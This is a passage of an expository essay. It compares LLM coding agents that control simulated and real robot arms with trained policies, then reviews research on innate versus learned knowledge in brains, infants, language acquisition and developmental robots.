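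The comparison with CaP-Agent0 doesn't show that the simpler harness is better, because the models also differed. Chu and colleagues copied the older scores from *CaP-X* and did not run Opus 5 in CaP-Agent0's harness. CaP-Agent0 used three older models, two of them with extended reasoning switched off. The model matters a great deal. On the longest LIBERO-PRO tasks, OpenRUA scored 72.5% with Opus 5 and 24.0% with the smaller Sonnet 5.

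The sensors also differed. CaP-Agent0's simulated robots had no function for reading force, which is a serious handicap when fitting a nut over a peg. That task alone accounts for 14 of the 31 percentage points between the two averages. OpenRUA also had a generous limit of 500 rounds or four hours per attempt. But CaP-Agent0 had helper functions drawn from earlier successes on the same tasks, which OpenRUA lacked.

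Chu and colleagues call their design "zero-abstraction", but people supplied more than the name suggests. The manual includes a general recipe for picking things up: find the object, move above it, descend in short bursts, close the gripper, check the gap between the fingers, and lift. It also includes a warning that closing the gripper all the way on an object can squeeze it out. Opus 5 often treated the tools as examples. On CaP-Bench, it ran the tool for moving the hand to a given position in 3% of attempts and read that tool's code without running it in another 41%.

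More elaborate harnesses are still useful. Supplying 3D perception tools raised scores in Robo-Harness K1, and in HomeBody, GPT-6 Astra used a library of skills to control a humanoid. *CaAP* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets a program choose which movements to record and hand control back to the model when an assumption fails. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the system reached the goal in 53.9% of attempts on six of LIBERO-PRO's eight task groups, compared with 18.0% for CaP-Agent0. OpenRUA scored 91.8% on the same groups, but here too the systems used different models.

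### Compared with trained policies

Vision-language-action models, which learn movements from demonstrations, do badly on LIBERO-PRO. Two of them, OpenVLA and π0, succeed more than 90% of the time on the original benchmark, LIBERO. But they scored 0% when researchers swapped the positions of objects or changed an instruction, for example from putting the moka pot on the stove to putting the frying pan there. The best of the 12 trained models that Huang and colleagues list scored 43.6%.

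These figures favour model-written code, but RoboCasa365, a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks, gives a more balanced picture. Some of its multi-step tasks are in the benchmark's pretraining data and others are not. The success rates in per cent that Chu and colleagues collected are:

| System | Single-step tasks | Multi-step, in the pretraining data | Multi-step, not in the pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
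| GR00T N1.5, a trained policy, pretraining only | 41.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| GR00T N1.5, further trained on demonstrations of the test tasks | 68.5 | 40.6 | 42.1 |
| RLDX-1, a trained policy | 60.0 | 21.3 | 5.0 |
| Harness VLA, a coding agent that directs RLDX-1 | 92.0 | 61.0 | 13.8 |
| OpenRUA | 61.1 | 26.3 | 28.1 |

OpenRUA did about equally well on both sets of multi-step tasks, as expected of a system that had practised neither. GR00T did better than OpenRUA throughout, but only after training on demonstrations of the test tasks. The combined system scored best on familiar tasks, although it had also practised beforehand and could check during an attempt whether it had succeeded.

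Trained policies are still better suited to fast and delicate movement. All of OpenRUA's results come from simulators that pause while the model generates its response, so they don't show whether the model could catch a rolling cup. On the longest LIBERO-PRO tasks, Opus 5 needed a median of 103 rounds, and an attempt cost $13.70 on average.

CaP-Bench has no task that resembles folding a shirt. Fu and colleagues found code unreliable for jobs that need continuous feedback, such as pouring. OpenRUA's success with the nut shows that force checks between short movements can be enough for some insertions. But the robots also lost soft and thin objects. In one kitchen task, the gripper kept closing on a straw while the robot drove, and the gap between its fingers shrank from 14 mm to 1 mm.

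### Toys on a real table

Talwar, Nijs and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent*, tried the approach on a real arm with Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough to run on one workstation. They gave it written instructions for three tasks: stacking one blue cup on another, putting a cylinder into a round hole, and threading a ring onto a rod. They then tested it five times on each of nine variations with different colours, sizes and shapes.

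The robot completed 30 of the 45 trials without help, including 20 of 25 with cups but only 7 of 15 with differently shaped blocks and holes. A cup task usually took between 4 and 14 minutes and a block task often took half an hour or more, mostly because the model spent so long reasoning. When the team rearranged the objects and asked for the same task again in the same session, the second attempt took about half as long.

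Some of the model's failures were very unlike a person's. In one trial, it mistook the rectangular hole for the square one and pushed the cube harder and harder until the arm shut itself down. In another, it spent forty minutes changing either the angle of the block or its position, but never both at once. The hand-written safety limits checked only the tip of the tool, so the body of the gripper once swung towards the arm and once hit the table.

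A robot that typically takes four to seven minutes to stack one cup on another is far from useful in a kitchen. A stronger model might do much better, but the simulated results can't show whether it would, because real sensors are noisier and a real scene can change while the robot is working.

### Whether the code counts as learned

The language model wrote the program that finds the nut, including its height limits of 0.825 and 1.3 metres. These limits are explicit numbers, like the threshold in Sobel's hand-engineered edge detector. Training gave the model the ability to write such a program, but didn't set the limits from examples of nuts. In Chollet's terms, the language model is the intelligent system and the nut program is one of the skill programs it produces.

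The case for preferring learned skills began with the observation that a hand-written program is mainly evidence of its programmer's understanding. When a language model writes the program, the model is the programmer, so by the same reasoning the program's success is evidence about the model, even though the code is explicit.

Code can be both explicit and learned from practice. Fu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to write programs for tasks such as stacking a red cube on a green one. Before training, the model wrote a program that moved the gripper to the green cube and opened it without first picking up the red one. After training, its program picked up the red cube and calculated the right height from the cubes' measured sizes. On a real arm, success rose from 3 to 19 of 25 attempts, compared with 21 for a human-written program.

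Asking who supplied the task-specific knowledge is more useful than asking whether a skill is explicit or learned. The early function that stacked objects got this knowledge from its author. In OpenRUA, engineers supplied the robot's software and general advice about picking things up, none of which mentions nuts. For GR00T, people supplied demonstrations of the tasks in the test, and its success on the multi-step tasks outside its pretraining data rose from 0.2% to 42.1%. A fully learned policy can therefore depend more on people's work on a particular task than an explicit program does.

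Talwar and colleagues' robot falls in between. People wrote the instructions for the cylinder, with some help from another language model, and Qwen had to adapt them for a cube.

This question has no clear answer when the knowledge comes from pretraining. Textbooks cover how to convert depth pixels into positions, and language models are trained on a lot of code by robotics engineers. CaP-Bench's tasks come from a public simulator, so Opus 5's training data may include programs for some of them. Opus 5 still had to measure the nut's position each time, but its general plan may have come from someone else's solution.

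Demonstrations also contain information that instructions leave out. In 14 attempts at opening a drawer, OpenRUA pulled it out by 62 to 136 mm, but the benchmark required more than 140 mm. In the human demonstrations, the drawer typically ended up 156 mm out. A policy trained on them could have learned to pull the drawer far enough, but OpenRUA's instruction didn't specify the required distance.

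It also matters whether the language model is still available when the task changes. After 15 practice attempts per task, Huang and colleagues chose the best program for each task, froze it, and ran it from new starting positions without calling the model again. These programs succeeded 73.1% of the time. A frozen program like this is as narrow as one written by an engineer, and when the robot needs to do something else, the model or an engineer has to write a new one.

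## What brains are born with and how much data children need

People can take up an unfamiliar chore without an engineer writing a new program for them, but they are born with a great deal of brain structure that didn't come from experience. A rule that favours machines with nothing built in would therefore favour machines quite unlike people, the clearest example of general intelligence we have. How much this weakens the case for preferring learning depends on how much structure the brain inherits from evolution, and what kind.

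### What fits in a genome

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that most animal behaviour is innate rather than the result of clever learning. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of the other species still digs like its biological parents. Children learn more than these animals do, but they manage with very few labelled examples. One program that answers questions about pictures was trained on more than 10 million pairs of questions and answers. A child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night, for a year to get that many examples.

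Natural selection can favour innate behaviour over learning. If one species is 98% competent at birth and another is 50% competent and needs a month to catch up, the first will outcompete the second, other things being equal. Learning is useful when details of the environment change within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

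Zador then asked how a genome could hold all this. Naming one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, and the brain has at least 1,000 connections per neuron:

```
genome:   3 × 10⁹ letters × 2 bits        = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 0.75 gigabytes
wiring:   10¹⁴ connections × 37 bits      = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits
```

Even if every letter of the human genome described the brain, the genome would be about 600,000 times too small to list the brain's connections. The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough, because the worm's 302 neurons have only about 7,000 connections, which would take about 7 kilobytes to list. In larger animals, the genome has to contain rules for growing the wiring, such as a rule that repeats one small circuit many times. Zador calls the genome's limited capacity the *genomic bottleneck*. He suspects that it is useful, because rules short enough to fit in the genome are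 more likely to work for several purposes. For instance, the parts of the cortex that handle sight and hearing have much the same wiring.

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that Zador co-wrote, tested the idea on artificial networks. A small network, representing the genome, generated the weights of a much larger one. The larger network could then do simple image-recognition tasks fairly well before any training of its own.

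However, the arithmetic doesn't show how much of the mind is innate. If the genome can't list the brain's connections, something else must determine most of them, which could be growth according to rules, as Zador thinks, or experience. The genome's 0.75 gigabytes, though far too small to describe the wiring, could easily hold a learning procedure and a good deal of knowledge.

### The drawbridge experiment

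The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's theory of core knowledge, which Chollet drew on for the ARC puzzles, proposes what some of that knowledge is. In an email that Marcus quotes, she counted at least six systems. Four cover the objects, goals, numbers and shapes that ARC assumes. Of the other two, one covers social beings and how they engage with each other, and the other covers the geometry of places. She doubted there were many more, because an infant with too many systems would struggle to work out which one to use. Spelke's précis of *What Babies Know* covers much the same areas and traces the discovery of core knowledge to research on visual perception.

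Infants can't answer questions, so researchers measure how long they look at things. In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (1985), Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman showed infants a screen that swung back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge, until the infants lost interest. They then put a box behind the screen, where the rising screen would hide it. In one event the screen stopped when it reached the hidden box. In the other it swung through the full half-circle, passing through the space where the box should have been.

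The infants looked reliably longer at the full swing, even though they had already grown bored with it and novelty alone should have made the shorter swing more interesting. Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that the infants knew the box was still there and expected it to stop the screen.

Infants sometimes prefer what is familiar, though, especially if they have not yet seen enough of it. *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?* (Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling, 2000) tested this by first getting each of 36 infants used to one of three events: the full swing with no block, the short swing that stopped at a block, or the impossible swing through a block. All the infants then saw the same four events. If infants understand that the impossible event is impossible, it should hold their attention whatever they saw beforehand. Bogartz and colleagues found that preferences for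 new or familiar sights explained the looking times.

A later experiment measured pupil size instead of looking times. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* (2020) reports that the pupil responses of 18-month-olds indicated expectations about hidden objects, while those of 10-month-olds did not. The 10-month-olds may still have had such expectations, and similar studies based on looking times have found them in younger infants. But the drawbridge result is less secure than its fame suggests.

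Even if the result holds, five-month-olds could have learned from five months of watching things bump into each other. Newly hatched chicks are better subjects in this respect because researchers can control everything they have seen. *The development of support intuitions and object causality in juvenile Eurasian jays* cites experiments in which such chicks had expectations about which objects a screen could hide, and found their bearings from the shape of structures unlike any they had been in. A brain can therefore have useful expectations about objects and places with almost no experience. It is less certain whether human infants get theirs in the same way.

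### Marcus's ten proposals

Marcus counted AlphaZero's tree search as innate machinery, and in a 2017 debate with Yann LeCun he listed ten things he thought AI systems might need built in. Three concern the form of thinking: structured representations like those of algebra, operations on variables, and the distinction between a type and a token (dogs in general as opposed to this dog). Five concern the world: the idea of an object, what objects can be used for, cause and effect, closeness in space and time, and the ability to represent sets, places, paths and lasting individuals. The last two are the ability to recognise a pattern wherever it appears and the ability to weigh costs against benefits. Marcus later regretted leaving out time.

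When the moderator pressed him, LeCun said that none of the ten needed to be innate. Marcus replied by citing LeCun's early work. In 1989 LeCun had written that good generalization usually requires some built-in knowledge of the task, and his convolutional networks built in the ninth item on the list.

That item now favours LeCun somewhat, because vision transformers learn much of it from data. The second and third items are harder to judge, because they are close to the points disputed in the past-tense debate and modern networks handle most of those cases without explicit variables.

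Marcus also argued that having fewer built-in parts is not better in itself. A young ibex on a cliff could die if it had to learn by falling, and a robot might likewise be better off leaving the factory able to walk. This is sensible engineering and a good reason not to mark a machine down for every built-in part. It does less to defend hand-engineering for a single task, which is what the argument from learning was aimed at. Marcus's list includes an idea of cause and effect, which would help with almost any task, but nothing that would tell a robot how to do a particular task such as making coffee. Deep Blue's table of rook values, by contrast, helped only with chess.

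### Ferrets with vision in the auditory cortex

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from ferrets. For *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) cut off the normal input to newborn ferrets' auditory thalamus, a relay station for sound. Nerve fibres from the eye grew into it, so the primary auditory cortex received their signals as it developed.

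In a normal visual cortex, each cell responds best to edges at a particular angle, and cells with similar preferences form patches that meet at points called pinwheel centres. The rewired auditory cortex developed the same features, and its cells were as selective for angle as those in a normal visual cortex. It also developed long-range connections that partly resembled those of visual cortex. But its patches were larger and less regular, with 1.1 pinwheel centres per square millimetre compared with 4.5 in normal visual cortex. In a companion experiment, when light reached the ferrets only through the new pathway, they responded to it as light rather than as sound. They could also tell finer stripes from coarser ones, though less sharply than with normal vision.

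Jacob Cannell's 2015 essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* used this experiment as part of an argument that the brain learns all its significant programs. Evolutionary psychologists had instead described the mind as a collection of specialised programs, each evolved for a job such as recognising faces or avoiding predators. In Cannell's view, evolution supplies only the learning machinery, a system of rewards, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits. He pointed out that some blind people find their way by clicking and listening to the echoes, using parts of the visual cortex. He also cited the limited size of the genome, which leaves little room for specialised programs. Four years later, Zador drew a nearly opposite conclusion from the same limit.

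Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, reject the usual interpretation of the ferret experiments. They argue that a brain area has reorganised only if it receives a new input, performs a computation it could not perform before, and thereby contributes to behaviour. They accept that the ferrets needed the rewired cortex to respond to light, because destroying it removed most of that ability. But noticing a light is a generic task that doesn't depend on the new map of angles. They think the auditory cortex processed the visual input much as it normally processes sound, and the original researchers had suggested something similar.

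This objection matters less for AI than it seems to, because if one basic circuit can process either sound or light, the cortex is fairly general, whatever we call the change. The ferret experiments don't show how much of the cells' preference for certain angles came from learning and how much came from a circuit that would have picked out contrasts in any signal. The altered connections suggest that the input partly shaped the cortex, though the untidy map suggests that a visual cortex is also partly prepared for vision in advance.

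Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argued in a 2022 series of essays that about 96% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex and the cerebellum, *learns from scratch*. He means that these parts produce useless output at first, like a network with random weights, and become useful only through learning during the person's life. In his account, evolution specified the workings of most of the rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, which supply reflexes, drives and rewards.

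Byrnes holds that the brain's learning procedures, large-scale layout and rewards are all innate, so he doesn't regard it as a blank slate. His view can also accommodate some of the evidence from newborns. For example, a simple detector in the brainstem could make a newborn turn towards faces, and the cortex could then learn about faces from what the infant sees. His claim that 96% of the brain by volume learns from scratch is still disputed, and volume is a poor measure of importance because the other 4% determines much of what the rest learns about.

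### If evolution counts as learning

Zador takes a position between Clune, who counted evolution as a kind of learning, and Marcus, who did not. He describes an outer loop, in which evolution adjusts a species over generations, and an inner loop, in which each animal learns during its life. Training an artificial network has to accomplish what both loops do, so he thinks "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for it as "supervised learning".

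The two loops pass on very different amounts of information. A language model with a trillion weights, stored in two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes, more than 2,500 times the capacity of the human genome. Evolution drew on the experience of countless animals, but the genome could carry only a compressed version of what worked.

If evolution counts as learning, a newborn resembles a pretrained model, so it is unfair to compare a child's few years of experience with everything a model was trained on. The word "learned" also becomes much less useful, because it would cover all of an animal's abilities, including the spider's hunting, which is about as narrow and fixed as a skill can be. One could even argue that Deep Blue's rook table was learned, since the people who wrote it had learned chess.

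If evolution doesn't count as learning, people would score lower on a measure based on the share of learned skills, because many of their abilities are innate. So the progress form of the criterion has a problem whether or not evolution counts. The comparative form does better because it is based on how widely a procedure works, which can be assessed for innate parts as well as learned ones. For example, an inherited expectation that solid things block each other is useful in situations that never arose in the past, while an inherited way of digging one shape of burrow is not.

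### A question that children get right

The longest dispute about innate knowledge concerns grammar. Since the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky has argued that the sentences a child hears are consistent with an infinite number of grammars, yet children reliably settle on the same complicated rules. He concluded that they are born with constraints specific to language, which he called Universal Grammar. This is the argument from the *poverty of the stimulus*, and its standard example is how to turn a statement into a question:

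```
The dog is hungry.                   →  Is the dog hungry?
The dog that is barking is hungry.   →  Is the dog that is barking hungry?
                             wrong:     Is the dog that barking is hungry?
```

One possible rule is to move the first "is" to the front. Another is to move the main clause's "is". Both work for the short sentence, but the first rule produces the wrong question from the longer one. The first rule looks simpler because it only requires going through the words in order, while the second requires knowing the sentence's structure. Chomsky argued that children hardly ever hear questions like the one formed from the longer sentence, so they can't have learned from examples which rule is right.

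In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama had 30 children aged three to five ask a Jabba the Hutt doll such questions. The children made many mistakes, but never the one the first rule predicts. Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz objected in 2002 that nobody had shown the decisive examples to be as rare as Chomsky assumed, and they found a fair number in written text.

Today's large language models form these questions easily without a built-in Universal Grammar, and some researchers have concluded that Chomsky was wrong. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, reply that this doesn't follow, because his argument is about what a learner can get from the language a child hears. The large models are excellent evidence that a skill can be learned from data, but whether it can be learned from as little data as people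 need is a separate question.

### A child's share of words

The difference in data is enormous:

| Learner | Amount of language |
|---|---|
| Child, by age five | About 50 million words |
| BabyLM contest, smaller track | Up to 10 million words |
| BabyLM contest, larger track | Up to 100 million words |
| Qwen3, a model that Alibaba released in 2025 | 36 trillion tokens, very roughly 27 trillion words |

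Companies seldom disclose how much text they use to train their newest models, so this comparison uses Qwen3. It was trained on about half a million times as many words as a five-year-old has heard. A child who hears 10 million words a year would need 2.7 million years to hear them all. Children's ability to see what people are talking about can't explain most of this gap, because blind children also learn grammar without much delay.

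The BabyLM Challenge, a contest that began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from an amount of text closer to what a child encounters. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a fourth edition, which adds Dutch and Chinese to English. The usual test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

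In Bazin and colleagues' comparison of the results so far, GPT-BERT, a winner of the second contest, has the best score on BLiMP, with 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%. But models do much worse on the constructions that Chomsky's argument is about. A small GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of these constructions. The same design did hardly better than chance at forming questions like the one about the barking dog, and increasing the training data from 10 to 50 million words didn't help. In an earlier experiment, networks trained on 9.6 million words of conversations with children also failed to follow the main-clause rule.

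The contest allows more training than its word limits suggest. Since 2025, models have been allowed to go through the text up to ten times, so one on the smaller track can process 100 million words, twice what a five-year-old has heard. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the contest does not limit computation. Much of the text also differs from what children hear, and one winner of the 2025 contest used no speech addressed to children.

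The kind of text seems to matter surprisingly little. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of either conversations with children or Wikipedia got the same score on BLiMP. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that children and language models learn in different ways, because getting a child's input should make a difference to a good model of a child. That is plausible, but BLiMP includes words that children don't know, which may have hidden an advantage of the childlike text.

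These results don't show that a learner needs Universal Grammar, and Bazin and colleagues don't claim that they do. The models in these experiments are small, and a better general learning method might succeed with the same words. But nobody has yet demonstrated the second claim for the hardest parts of grammar.

### Languages that no one could speak

Chomsky also objected that language models learn impossible languages, ones no human could acquire, just as easily as real ones, so we can learn nothing about human language from them. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by altering the BabyLM text. In some versions they shuffled or reversed the words. In another, they put the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural four words after the verb, a rule based on counting that no known language uses. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on each version. The models learned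 real English more efficiently than the impossible versions, although nobody had built in a preference for it.

The finding has not held up well across languages. Imry Ziv and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with a wider range of languages and alterations, and in most cases GPT-2 learned the impossible version as easily as the original. If this result holds, the network lacks some preference that children have. That could be part of the reason it needs more data, since a learner that considers fewer possible languages needs fewer sentences to find the right one.

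### One child's view

Other experiments limit both the images and the language a network is trained on. An Australian child known as Sam wore a head-mounted camera for a couple of hours a week between the ages of 6 and 25 months. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a network on 61 hours of the video, about 1% of Sam's waking life, with transcripts of what people said to him. The network converts each picture and utterance into a list of numbers. Training makes the two lists more alike when the picture and utterance occurred together, and less alike when they didn't.

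To test the network, the researchers gave it a word, such as "ball", and four pictures from the recordings. It chose the right picture 62% of the time across 22 words, where guessing would give 25%. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, scored 67% on the same test. The network's score fell to 35% with pictures of 64 kinds of object on plain backgrounds, which looked quite unlike Sam's home.

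Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained networks on about 200 hours of one child's video, without any words. The best of them performed about 70% as well as a strong network trained on ImageNet across a range of visual tests.

These experiments are good evidence that a network with no built-in idea of an object, one of the things Marcus listed, can learn some early word meanings from a small part of one child's experience. They don't show that a network could learn as Sam did. The transcripts had already divided the speech into words, which an infant has to do alone. The camera also pointed wherever Sam turned his head, so whatever made him turn towards a ball, innate or learned, was selecting the network's training data.

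### Robots that were supposed to grow up

Some roboticists used the child as a model for the whole system. In a 2001 article in *Science*, Juyang Weng of Michigan State University and six co-authors proposed *autonomous mental development*. The co-authors included James McClelland, from the past-tense debate, and Mriganka Sur, from the ferret experiments. Programmers would not know which tasks the robot would meet, so they would write a developmental program that contained nothing about any particular task. After the robot's "birth", they could not change its internal workings and could teach it only as people teach a child, by showing, talking, guiding and rewarding.

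Weng's rule is stricter than the roadmap workshop's requirement that new tasks need no reprogramming. It would exclude today's robot models, because their developers retrain them for chosen tasks. A robot that became capable under this rule would be very strong evidence of generality, since nobody could have built in its skills by hand.

Weng's group built a robot called SAIL to try this out. Trainers steered it through corridors by pushing on its touch sensors, and it learned to find its way by sight. It also learned to connect spoken commands with movements that trainers had guided it through. Other groups studied what such a robot should do when nobody is teaching it. In 2007 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues gave a Sony robot dog a reward for making progress in predicting what would happen:

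```
reward = earlier prediction error − recent prediction error
```

If the robot dog's error in predicting what happens when it swats a toy falls from 0.5 to 0.3, it earns a reward of 0.2. It earns nothing from a blank wall, because the error is already 0, or from random noise, because the error never falls. On a play mat, the dog moved through stages without being told to. It began with disorganised movements, then bit the toy that could be bitten and swatted the one that could be swatted, and later directed sounds at another robot that answered.

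Related curiosity rewards later helped programs explore *Montezuma's Revenge*, the Atari game in Metaculus's question. But no developmental robot has come close to the abilities of a two-year-old, and the robots that now tidy kitchens in unfamiliar homes learned their skills from pretraining and thousands of hours of recorded demonstrations. One reason is that a single robot learning in real time gathers only one year of experience per year. Zador's argument suggests that the developmental programs were also too small. A human infant also learns in real time from one body, but starts with the results of several hundred million years of evolution.
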